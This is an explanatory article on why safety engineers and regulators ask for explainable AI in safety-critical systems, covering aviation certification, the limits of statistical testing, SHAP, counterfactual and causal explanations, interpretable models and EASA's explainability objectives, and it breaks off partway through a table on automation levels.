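# Explainability requirements for AI in safety-critical engineering

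## Why do safety engineers ask AI systems for explanations?

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can kill or injure people, such as flight controls, car brakes, infusion pumps and reactor protection systems. Before such a system enters service, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. That decision depends on assurance, the work of justifying confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. In many industries the developer presents the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

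Manufacturers now want to put AI components into safety-critical systems, and engineers and regulators often respond by asking that the AI be explainable. An explanation here is information given to a person about how or why an AI system produces its outputs, and explainability is the ability of a system, with its tools and documents, to provide one. The request is easiest to understand by comparison with the older method of approving software, which depends on people being able to read what they approve.

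### How conventional software gains approval

Aviation has one of the most codified versions of the method. Engineers first list the ways a function can fail, then rate how bad each failure would be and set a limit on how often it may happen. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the example of an emergency braking system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are already watching for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows up to once in a thousand flight hours. Life-critical functions have a much lower limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the usual figure at between one failure in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours.

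The engineers then divide the ceiling among the parts of the system and write requirements for each part. One of Pai's requirements is that the software shall confirm a sign whenever at least six images in a run of twelve contain a detection. A programmer can implement that requirement in a few lines of code, a reviewer can check the code against it, and a tester can feed in runs with five, six and seven detections.

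DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, makes this kind of checking systematic. Developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, its test cases and their results, as *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes. The links run in both directions, so developers can also find code that serves no requirement. Testers record which parts of the code their tests exercise, because an untested branch may contain an unintended function. The work required increases with the severity of the hazard, from Level E (no safety effect) to Level A (catastrophic).

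Engineers assign a failure probability to hardware, which wears out. Pai notes that the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid such numbers for software and rely on rigorous development to find and correct errors. This approach assumes that people who can read the requirements and the code, and trace one to the other, will catch the mistakes that matter.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

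In Pai's braking system, the twelve-image rule takes its input from a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them on thousands of labelled images until the network's outputs match the labels well enough. Pai requires the network to detect the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one, but does not specify what in the image the network should use to detect it.

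Pai puts the difference formally. Let *g* be the function that maps every possible input to its correct output, and *f* the function that the network has learned. The network is correct if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* in its domain. The requirements for conventional software describe *g*, at least in outline, and the reviewer compares the code with them, but for a learned component *g* is usually unknown. If someone could write down which arrangements of pixels count as a No Entry sign, a programmer could code the rule and there would be little reason to train a network.

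Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined how DO-178C applies to neural networks. Traceability fails because nobody can map the values of the weights to particular functions of the network. Code coverage is still easy to achieve but is no longer informative, because the differences between a good network and a bad one are in the weights, which coverage doesn't measure. The code of a typical network is a sequence of arithmetic operations with hardly any branches, and they cite earlier work in which a single random test input exercised 100% of it.

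They found a way to satisfy the standard at Level D, the second lowest, by treating the trained network as a detailed software requirement. Level D sets no objectives for such requirements, so the missing links do not prevent compliance. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it works only where the standard requires little. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a follow-up project, aimed one level higher by running two dissimilar networks side by side. The second network adds redundancy but does not make either network easier to interpret.

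Part of the difficulty arises before training starts. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for learning systems rarely come as a complete formal specification. They are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and the unstated expectations of experts. Engineers can often write down the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions for which they design an AI component and show that it works. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines one for detecting runways from an approaching aircraft. This domain runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within three degrees to either side, on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, in optimal weather, at runways with a particular pattern of painted stripes. It describes where the detector has to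 work but contains no rule for telling a runway from a road.

### A runway detector that scores 99.9%

In an invented example, a company has built a runway detector. A camera in the nose of the aircraft sends images to a neural network, which draws a box around the runway. The company tests the network on 20,000 images from airports that were not in the training data, and the network finds the runway in 19,980 of them, or 99.9%.

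The test score doesn't show which cues the network uses to find the runway. It may use the painted stripes and the edges of the tarmac, as a pilot would hope, or it may use the approach lights, the mown grass alongside, or the runway's usual position near the middle of the picture. As long as these cues occur together in the test images, a network that relies on any of them can earn the same score. But some airfields have no approach lights, and in a strong crosswind the nose points away from the runway, so the runway may not be near the middle of the picture. A network that relies on those cues could fail in these conditions. The worry is realistic. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that a learned model's structure may not match the features a human would use, and that some image classifiers go wrong when someone adds noise too faint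 for a person to notice.

The score also doesn't show how the system performs in conditions outside the test set. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance can drop in such conditions. They trained a detector on 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 airports and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night-time photographs from eight others. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both whether the detector finds the runway and how tightly it fits a box around it. The detector scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. When the team added simulated night images to the training data, the best version reached 43.8 at night. The test sets were small, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. These engineers knew to test at night because a runway obviously looks different in the dark, but engineers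 can't build a test set for a condition that nobody has thought of.

The twenty misses may or may not share a cause. Suppose the aircraft uses Pai's rule and fails to confirm the runway only if the network misses it in seven or more of twelve images. If each image carries an independent 0.1% chance of a miss, the chance of seven or more misses is below one in a billion billion. If the misses come from something that persists across all twelve images, such as glare off a wet surface, then a network that misses the runway in one image will miss it in all of them, and the chance of failure is about one in a thousand. The 99.9% score is compatible with both figures. Pai's calculation assumes independence, and whether that assumption holds depends on why the network misses runways.

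### The arithmetic of testing

An obvious reply is to test more. For modest safety targets this works, and a short calculation shows where it stops working.

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in any given hour, and let the hours be independent. The probability of *n* hours without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). After *n* hours without failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value for which the probability of that record is at least 5%. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that the risk was zero.

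The rule requires 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months of continuous running, to support a ceiling of one failure in a thousand hours. For a ceiling of one in a billion hours, it requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take a single aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight and a fleet of a thousand about 342 years. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour, they found that the expected wait for a single failure was more than a million years.

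These figures are optimistic because they assume that test conditions resemble service conditions. They also apply only to one fixed version of the system. If the company retrains its runway detector after a failure, the new weights make it a different function, and the old test hours are no longer direct evidence about it.

The same calculation applies to ordinary software, which Butler and Finelli were writing about when they argued that statistical testing cannot establish very high reliability. Approval of conventional software has therefore always relied mostly on people who understand why the code does what it does. With machine learning, engineers lose that understanding and have only the tests, which were never sufficient for the worst hazards. Safety engineers' best reason for wanting explanations is the hope of recovering some of the understanding they used to get by reading the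 code.

Explanations may not be the only remedy for the limits of testing, and they may not work. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) agree that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works and how it fails, but they doubt that anyone can get this knowledge from an opaque model. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box and surround it with independent checks, so that the knowledge engineers need is about the system as a whole.

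### Who asks, and what they must decide

People use the word "explainable" to mean different things, partly because they have different decisions to make. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose requirements are the subject of a later section, distinguishes four groups: those who develop an AI application, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who analyse its behaviour afterwards.

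The developer of the runway detector has twenty missed runways and must decide whether to change the data, change the network or release it. An explanation is useful to the developer if it leads to the cause of the misses, and it can be as technical as necessary. The certifier must decide whether the detector is acceptable for its stated use, and so needs to know before the first passenger flight how the network behaves across the whole operational design domain, which an explanation of one image does little to show.

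The operator, in this case the pilot, decides whether to continue the approach or go around. The pilot may have only a few seconds, and a diagram of the network's inner layers would hinder the decision. If the landing goes wrong, an accident investigator has to work out whether the detector contributed and whether other aircraft with the same software should keep flying. The investigator has weeks or months but needs records from the moment of the event, which exist only if someone decided in advance to keep them.

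McDermid and colleagues draw up a longer list that includes patients, insurers and the courts. They add that a method that shows which inputs weighed most in a prediction describes the model but gives no good reason to rely on it. To give such a reason, somebody has to justify the human choices behind the model, such as which images went into the training set and how many false alarms the company accepted in exchange for fewer misses.

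### Two tests for an explanation

An explanation can undermine safety by misdescribing the model or by leading people to trust the model when they should not.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a company's engineers produce a coloured overlay marking the parts of each image that supposedly mattered to a runway detector, and the colour falls on the runway. Most people would find this reassuring, but if the network in fact relies on the approach lights, the overlay is unfaithful and a certifier would be worse off for having seen it. The first thing to check about any explanation is therefore whether it is faithful. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that justifications constructed after the fact can create a false sense of understanding, especially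 when they imitate human reasoning, and they want engineers to validate explanations.

Safety engineers also ask whether an explanation helps people match their trust to the system's reliability, both case by case and overall. This match is called trust calibration, and researchers measure it by counting how often people accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. A pilot with well-calibrated trust relies on the runway detector in clear daylight, where it is nearly always right, but looks out of the window when snow covers the runway.

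Even a faithful explanation can fail to alert the pilot to an error. The overlay might show exactly which pixels the network used, yet look much the same when the box is in the wrong place. A pilot who saw it on every landing would come to trust the detector more, even on approaches where the box is wrong.

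## What counts as an explanation in safety assurance?

Most published definitions describe an explanation by its effect on a person. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four of them and draws up a common version, in which an explanation is information that helps a particular kind of person understand a particular matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The paper then narrows this definition by requiring the information to be provably correct and the help to be measurable. The narrower definition suits systems like the paper's smart coffee machine, whose designers work from a model of how it behaves. Nobody has such a model of a trained neural network, so under the narrower definition an engineer could not call anything an explanation of the network until somebody had proved it correct. The wider definition is more practical for safety work,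 with faithfulness checked separately.

Under the wider definition, engineers use the word for at least five different things.

| Kind of explanation | What the engineer receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The model itself, in a form that a person can follow | How does the system compute any of its outputs? |
| Feature attribution | A score for each input | How much did each input contribute to this output? |
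| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that gives a different output | What would have to change for the output to change? |
| Causal chain | A sequence of causes that runs from a condition in the world to a hazard | How does this condition lead to harm, and where could we break the sequence? |
| Account of development decisions | People's reasons for their choices of data, model and error rates | Why is it reasonable to build and use the system this way? |

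Some language models also write out their reasoning in words, which raises problems of its own.

### One output or the whole model

An explanation can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the whole model. An interpretable model provides both, because a person who can follow the whole computation can also follow it for one input. Attributions and counterfactuals are usually local, and McDermid and colleagues note that local methods are far more common than global ones for complex models.

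Local explanations, which cover individual predictions, are awkward for a certifier, who has to judge the whole model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that nobody can deduce anything definite from current local explanations unless the developer guarantees that the model's decision function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Without such a guarantee, the paper concludes, they are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses.

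### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution is nevertheless the kind of explanation engineers meet most often. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of 84 papers on explainable AI for autonomous driving found one attribution method, SHAP, more often than any other. Vinuesa and colleagues defend SHAP's use in engineering and describe a project in which it identified the most influential structures in a turbulent flow. The engineers then used those structures to train an effective flow controller.

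Attribution can show differences between models that their test scores do not. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to come off it within the hour. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 86.5% and 87.1%. Attribution scores showed that the slightly more accurate network gave noticeable weight to age and gender. The other gave them almost none and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues warn that a model can be biased even if it ignores age and gender, but the attribution scores gave a regulator a reason to ask about bias that the accuracies alone did not.

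SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its output. Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when the inputs in a subset *S* have their actual values and the rest have baseline values, which stand for "no information". The score of input *i* is

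φᵢ = Σ ( |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ) × ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ),

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*.

The score of an input is the average change in the output when that input switches from its baseline to its actual value, with all inputs switched one at a time in random order. In the formula, the fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The scores always add up to the total change in the output. The number of subsets doubles with every extra input and passes a million at twenty inputs, so software has to approximate the scores.

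### Two alarms with the same scores

In one example, an alarm has two sensors, A and B. Both are on, the alarm is sounding, and the baseline is both sensors off. The designer may have wired the alarm to sound only when both are on, or when either is on.

| Sensors on | Both-sensors alarm | Either-sensor alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

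Two inputs have two possible orders, each with weight ½. In the both-sensors alarm, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after B, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. In the either-sensor alarm, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after B, so its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. B also scores ½ in each alarm, so the two alarms have identical scores.

Suppose the wire to sensor A breaks and A reads "off". The both-sensors alarm stops sounding, but the either-sensor alarm continues. If a sensor is instead stuck on "on", it can set off the either-sensor alarm by itself when nothing is wrong. An engineer who has only the scores can't tell which fault to guard against.

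The scores here are exact, so better software would not change them. The alarms differ in their interaction, which is the effect of the pair beyond the separate effects of A and B: *v*(A, B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none). It is +1 for the both-sensors alarm and −1 for the either-sensor alarm. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two sensors. Adding each sensor's share to its separate effect gives a score of 0 + ½ = ½ in the both-sensors alarm and 1 − ½ = ½ in the either-sensor alarm.

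Attributions for other inputs would reveal the difference. With only A on, A scores 0 in the both-sensors alarm and 1 in the either-sensor alarm. An engineer can check all four combinations of two sensors, but not every combination of pixel values in a camera image. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations that only identify which attributes a model used from those that describe how it used them. They put saliency maps in the first group, and decision trees and chains of rules in the second.

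### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation distinguishes the two alarms. The smallest change that silences the both-sensors alarm is turning off one sensor, while silencing the either-sensor alarm requires turning off both.

McDermid and colleagues credit Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with introducing counterfactual explanations to machine learning. In a hospital, such an explanation might describe the change in a patient's condition or treatment that would lead the model to recommend discharge. The change should be as small as possible, or the explanation will include factors that did not affect the recommendation.

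*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of explanation in accident analysis. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs a sufficient explanation, which is a minimal set of conditions that is enough to produce the failure. An engineer who wants to prevent it needs a necessary explanation, which is a minimal set of conditions whose removal stops the failure. If an alarm sounds only when sensors A and B both trigger, the two triggers together are sufficient, and removing either one stops the alarm. If either sensor can set off the alarm alone, one trigger is sufficient, and stopping the alarm means removing both.

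Their main example is a simulated car with a neural-network controller that crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 prevents it. An engineer who had only the sufficient explanation of obstacles 3, 5 and 6 might have moved obstacle 3 and expected the crash not to recur.

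Finding such sets takes a lot of simulation, since 19 obstacles can be combined in hundreds of thousands of ways. On every track, a search that started with the obstacles most likely to matter needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search, with totals ranging from 110 to 2,305. A necessary explanation guarantees only that the car no longer fails in the same way. The car might still hit something else.

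Counterfactuals for images can also be uninformative, because imperceptible noise can mislead some classifiers. The smallest change that makes the runway detector miss a runway may be a meaningless scatter of pixels. Yaacov and colleagues avoid this by restricting their search to removing whole obstacles, which gives an engineer an answer to act on.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose an airline studies how approach lights affect the runway detector.

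- **Association.** How often does the detector miss the runway on approaches where the lights are on? Pearl writes this as *P*(miss | lights on), and flight records can answer it.
- **Intervention.** How often would the detector miss if the airport switched the lights on for every approach? This is *P*(miss | *do*(lights on)).
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular evening the lights were off and the detector missed the runway. Would it have found the runway if the lights had been on and everything else had been the same?

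A factor's association with failures can differ sharply from its effect on them. If airports switch the lights on mainly in poor visibility, the records will show more misses with the lights on, even if the lights help the detector. An engineer who mistook this association for an effect would recommend switching the lights off.

Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP and saliency maps at the level of association and argue that no amount of engineering will make them suitable for answering questions about intervention. This is right about the world outside the model, but the alarm calculation did intervene on the model itself. It set each sensor to "on" or "off" and recorded the result, although the averaging then discarded the individual results. Intervening on a model's inputs is also different from intervening on the world. For example, brightening some pixels in software shows how the network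 reacts to those pixels, but not how rain changes the whole picture.

Counterfactual explanations have the same limit, despite their name. The ventilator model might change its prediction if the patient's recorded breathing rate were lower. That is a fact about the model, and it doesn't imply that a drug that slows the patient's breathing would make the patient ready to come off the ventilator.

### From triggering condition to hazard

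Safety engineers have their own tradition of causal explanation, tracing how a fault leads to an error and then to a failure. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts this tradition to learned components and proposes it as the basis for a safety case. In the adapted chain, a limitation in the training data or model design leaves the model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and the model produces an error. If later checks in the system do not compensate for the error, the system takes an unsafe action.

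For the runway detector, a chain might start with a training set that contains few pictures of wet runways, so the network never learned to handle glare. On a wet evening, glare hides the painted stripes and the network misses the runway in all twelve images. The confirmation rule can't make up for that, so the crew gets no guidance. Each link suggests a remedy, such as more wet-weather images, a second sensor or a limit on use in the rain. A list of attribution scores doesn't point to these remedies because it doesn't show how each step led to the next.

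Burton takes the term "triggering condition" from ISO 21448, a car-safety standard that covers hazards arising without any malfunction. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the standard's model, in which a triggering condition leads to an erroneous output from a component, which in turn leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard defines a triggering condition in terms of hazardous behaviour, but explains hazardous behaviour in terms of triggering conditions. Engineers therefore have to decide what behaviour is hazardous, without referring to triggering conditions, before they can say what triggers it.

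A causal chain also gives the argument in a safety case a clear structure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a root-cause argument, in which developers report the failures they observed, test competing hypotheses about the cause, and show that a particular fix removes the hazard.

The hard part of a causal explanation is getting the chain right. A causal graph can be as wrong as a list of importance scores, and it may be more persuasive. Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to learn a causal graph for one of the company's driving models from 1,996 driving clips, which they had disturbed in seven ways. At their strictest statistical setting, the graph linked only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path. It missed fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors, although a plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips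 showed that all seven had an effect. In one case, extra brightness shifted the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and the causal graph pointed to a symptom further down the chain.

### The decisions behind the model

Even a correct causal chain does not explain why anyone accepted the risk. Explaining that requires the account of human decisions that McDermid and colleagues ask for, since people, not the model, are answerable for the system.

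Developers of a self-driving car should be able to explain how they know that their training images cover every kind of road junction in the country. They should also be able to justify how they balance false detections of pedestrians against missed ones. A car that mistakes a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian will brake unnecessarily, and developers may accept more of these errors in order to miss fewer real pedestrians. No analysis of the finished network can show whether that trade-off was reasonable.

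Sheh and Monteath similarly argue, from a technical perspective, that explanation researchers have largely neglected how a model came to be the way it is. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a saliency map may show which part of the turtle influenced the classification. An explanation that traces the mistake back to the training data may also show where else the system will make it and how to fix it.

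### Rudin's case for interpretable models

All the explanations so far are of opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should instead build models that people can understand in the first place. She argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm.

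Part of the case for interpretable models is that their explanations are faithful, since the explanation is the computation. A post hoc explanation that agreed with the black box on every input would be a complete model, and engineers could use it in the black box's place. An explanation simpler than the black box will usually disagree with it on some inputs. Sheh and Monteath add that, in general, nobody can find out where or by how much without probing the model.

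The other part is about accuracy. Many engineers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box and criticizes most developers for never trying to build an alternative.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a reason why the assumption often fails. Many datasets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The effect is strongest where outcomes are noisy, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. Complicated models fit the noise in the training data and then do worse on new data, so developers move to simpler families of models, where many candidates perform about equally well. A large set of good models is likely to include one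 that a person can read.

Rudin calls a model "simple" if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a carefully optimised decision tree or an additive model, which adds together one curve for each variable. Rudin's own experience supports the argument. From 2007, Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The power company's engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

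### What readable models cost on tables of data

Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared four kinds of black box with a readable additive model on 13 datasets. They measured how often each model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 91.7% and the additive model 90.0%, so the additive model misordered about a fifth more pairs.

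Selbæk and Hammer also built a predictor from SHAP scores alone, and it reached 89.5%. They conclude that their evidence leans against Rudin, since a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and reveals nearly as much as the additive model would. But they attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions between variables, which explanations of this kind cannot convey. A safety engineer may therefore draw a different conclusion, because the extra accuracy comes from behaviour that the explanation leaves out, and the two alarms show that interactions can determine what happens when a sensor fails. The study also didn't test the optimised decision trees that Rudin recommends, which can represent interactions in readable form.

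The choice of readable model greatly affects performance. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the classes. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.224, a decision tree 0.448, the paper's proposed model 0.634, and XGBoost, a widely used black box, 0.638. The proposed model came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets but fell clearly behind on the other, scoring 0.878 against 0.942. However, it is a neural network with an added component meant to make its internal features readable, so a person can follow it only as far as those features mean something.

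Broader evidence is still thin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluates 16 interpretable models, notes that developers have little guidance on which to choose. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as contested and reports the view that this is partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability. Without one, whether a study finds a trade-off can depend on how it defines interpretability.

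### Images and language

Rudin's argument for simple models is harder to apply to the runway detector. A picture of a runway always shows a runway, so the data mostly lacks the noise that lets simple models perform as well as complex ones. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Pixels are also harder to interpret than medical variables. An additive model can use a curve to show how a patient's age affects its prediction, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel would be meaningless.

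Developers can sometimes use expert knowledge to make an interpretable model as accurate as a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) replies to Rudin that this requires building a lot of specialist knowledge into the model, so developers avoid losing accuracy but have more work to do. It also cites particle physicists who expect a real loss of performance. An aircraft maker may find the extra work worthwhile, but someone has to know what to build in, and engineers lacked that knowledge when they turned to a trained network.

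Another risk is that a model is called interpretable but people cannot understand it. Sheh and Monteath observe that one could print every weight in a neural network and every signal that passes through it. The printout would accurately record the computation but be useless to a reader. A decision tree with 50,000 branches has the same defect. A design that seems readable can also contain an opaque part. Suppose a detector reports that it found a runway because part of the image resembles a stored picture of painted stripes. A pilot can understand that explanation, but if a deep network computes the resemblance, that step is still opaque, and the match may depend on the colour of the grass beside the stripes.

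McDermid and colleagues take a middle position. They would restrict developers mainly to interpretable models where people must understand them, and weigh performance against explainability elsewhere. They doubt that drivers could use an explanation while a self-driving car is moving, so a more powerful model may be justified if investigators can still analyse it after an incident.

Engineers can also divide the system, as Pai does by putting a readable confirmation rule after an opaque network. A reviewer can check the rule completely but still needs other evidence about why the network detects a sign in one image and misses it in the next.

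## What do regulators and standards require an explanation to show?

EASA has set out in unusual detail what it will ask a company to show when the company offers an explanation as evidence for an AI component. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, contains 19 numbered objectives on explainability, EXP-01 to EXP-19.

The Concept Paper is non-binding guidance that EASA wrote to show applicants what it is likely to expect. Until formal rules exist, EASA can refer to the paper's objectives when it certifies a particular system. EASA also suggests means of compliance for many of the objectives. A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts as showing that an applicant has met a requirement. EASA calls these means "anticipated" because it expects research and industry standards to complete them.

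### What EASA means by explainability

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people information on how an AI application produces its results. The information must be understandable, reliable, relevant, appropriately detailed and given at an appropriate time. Most of these conditions concern whether the information suits the person receiving it. Only "reliable" concerns whether the information is true, and the definition does not specify what makes an explanation reliable.

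EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. *Development and post-operational explainability* is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who certify it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. Engineers and investigators want to know in detail how inputs lead to outputs, where the model performs badly and whether it is biased. *Operational explainability* is for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done, in the time their task allows.

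EASA also wants explanations given to engineers to help make the system trustworthy, and those given to end users to help build trust in it. Unlike trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, trust is an attitude of the user and may be misplaced.

For both audiences, explanation supplements other evidence. Applicants must first carry out what EASA calls learning assurance. They look for and correct errors in the data and the training process, then show that the trained model performs well enough on new data and under disturbed conditions. EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence this work provides, so an applicant can't substitute a good explanation for a good test result.

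### What engineers and investigators should receive

Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than end users who needs an explanation, along with their roles and expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant should work out what each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours.

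That claim is hard to support. EXP-02 in effect substitutes explanations for the search for code that serves no requirement. An explanation can reveal an unintended behaviour, for example by showing that a runway detector reacts to the approach lights. Showing that a system has no unintended behaviours is much harder, because saliency maps for 1,000 images reveal little about the next one.

Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses the methods and must document them. For image networks, EASA's examples include pictures of the patterns that parts of the network respond to, which describe the model as a whole, and saliency maps, which describe a single output. EASA expects research to produce better techniques. EXP-03 does not require the applicant to test whether the chosen method is faithful.

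EXP-04 calls for an indication of how confident the system is in its outputs, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. The indication is useful only if it matches how often the system is correct. If a runway detector reports 90% confidence for each of 1,000 images, about 900 of its boxes should be in the right place. If only 700 are, a pilot who relies on the reported confidence will accept 300 wrong boxes while expecting about 100.

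Under EXP-05, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside the operational design domain, in range and in distribution. If the domain starts 6,000 metres before the runway, an image from 7,000 metres is out of range. A change in distribution is less obvious because every image may still be in range. If most of the images were taken at dusk but most of the training images were taken at midday, the test score may no longer reflect how the detector performs. Under EXP-06 and EXP-07, the system should similarly monitor its outputs and their confidence, and under EXP-08 the applicant should record the results.

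EXP-09 covers recording in general. Airlines need records to check that they are using the system safely, manufacturers need them to notice when performance drifts, and official investigators need them to reconstruct accidents. For investigators, EASA wants the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, and enough information to identify moments when the crew and the system stopped working together properly. Recording has to start automatically by the time the AI begins to operate. On an aircraft, the data has to go into crash-resistant memory that keeps it for long periods without power.

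Investigators who have the recorded inputs and the same version of the network can rerun it with an input changed and see whether the output changes. They can therefore construct counterfactual explanations even if the manufacturer supplied none.

EXP-04 to EXP-09 use "explanation" loosely, since a confidence score or an out-of-range warning doesn't explain why the network missed a runway. But engineers can test a monitor more directly than a saliency map, for example by feeding in an image from 7,000 metres and seeing whether the warning appears. EASA expects these six objectives to apply again after every type of model change it lists.

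### What pilots and controllers should receive

Under EXP-10, the applicant should decide what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to their task. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous.

EXP-12 is stricter and treats an explanation as relevant if it lets the user assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. An overlay that looks much the same whether the box is right or wrong would not meet this condition, even if it is faithful.

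EASA suggests that an acceptable explanation might give the system's goal, the conditions that the training covered, the features of the situation that the system took into account, any trade-off between risk and cost, and the sources of the data. Naming the sources helps because, for example, two pilots who consult different weather sources may disagree without knowing why. EASA also suggests listing the weight of each factor in a decision. This list, a feature attribution, may not be enough by itself, because two alarms wired differently can have identical attribution scores.

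EXP-13 and EXP-14 concern the level of detail in an explanation. A novice may need a fuller explanation than an expert, and a pilot in an emergency needs a shorter one than a pilot at cruising altitude. EASA recognises that a long explanation takes attention away from the task, while a very short one may leave the user puzzled. Designers can fix the level of detail, let users set it or have the system adapt it to the situation.

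EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover when an explanation should be given. EASA wants an AI system that can lower the undercarriage to inform the crew beforehand, because doing so affects how the aircraft flies. In other cases the explanation can come during the action, afterwards or on request. EASA also counts what users learn in training as explanation, and calls this latent explainability. For example, a pilot who has learned that the runway detector struggles with glare can work out why the box marking the runway has disappeared on a wet evening.

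EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation in the most urgent situations, because the user could not take it in. The explanation comes too late to help with the decision, so the user has to rely on training and warnings. EASA therefore asks for training in how to respond when the system leaves its operational design domain or its confidence drops (EXP-18), and for information about unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act (EXP-19).

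### How the demand changes with automation

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, and the user's need for explanations depends on the class.

| Level | What the AI does | What the end user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what the user perceives, as a better traffic display does | Nothing beyond what existing design rules require |
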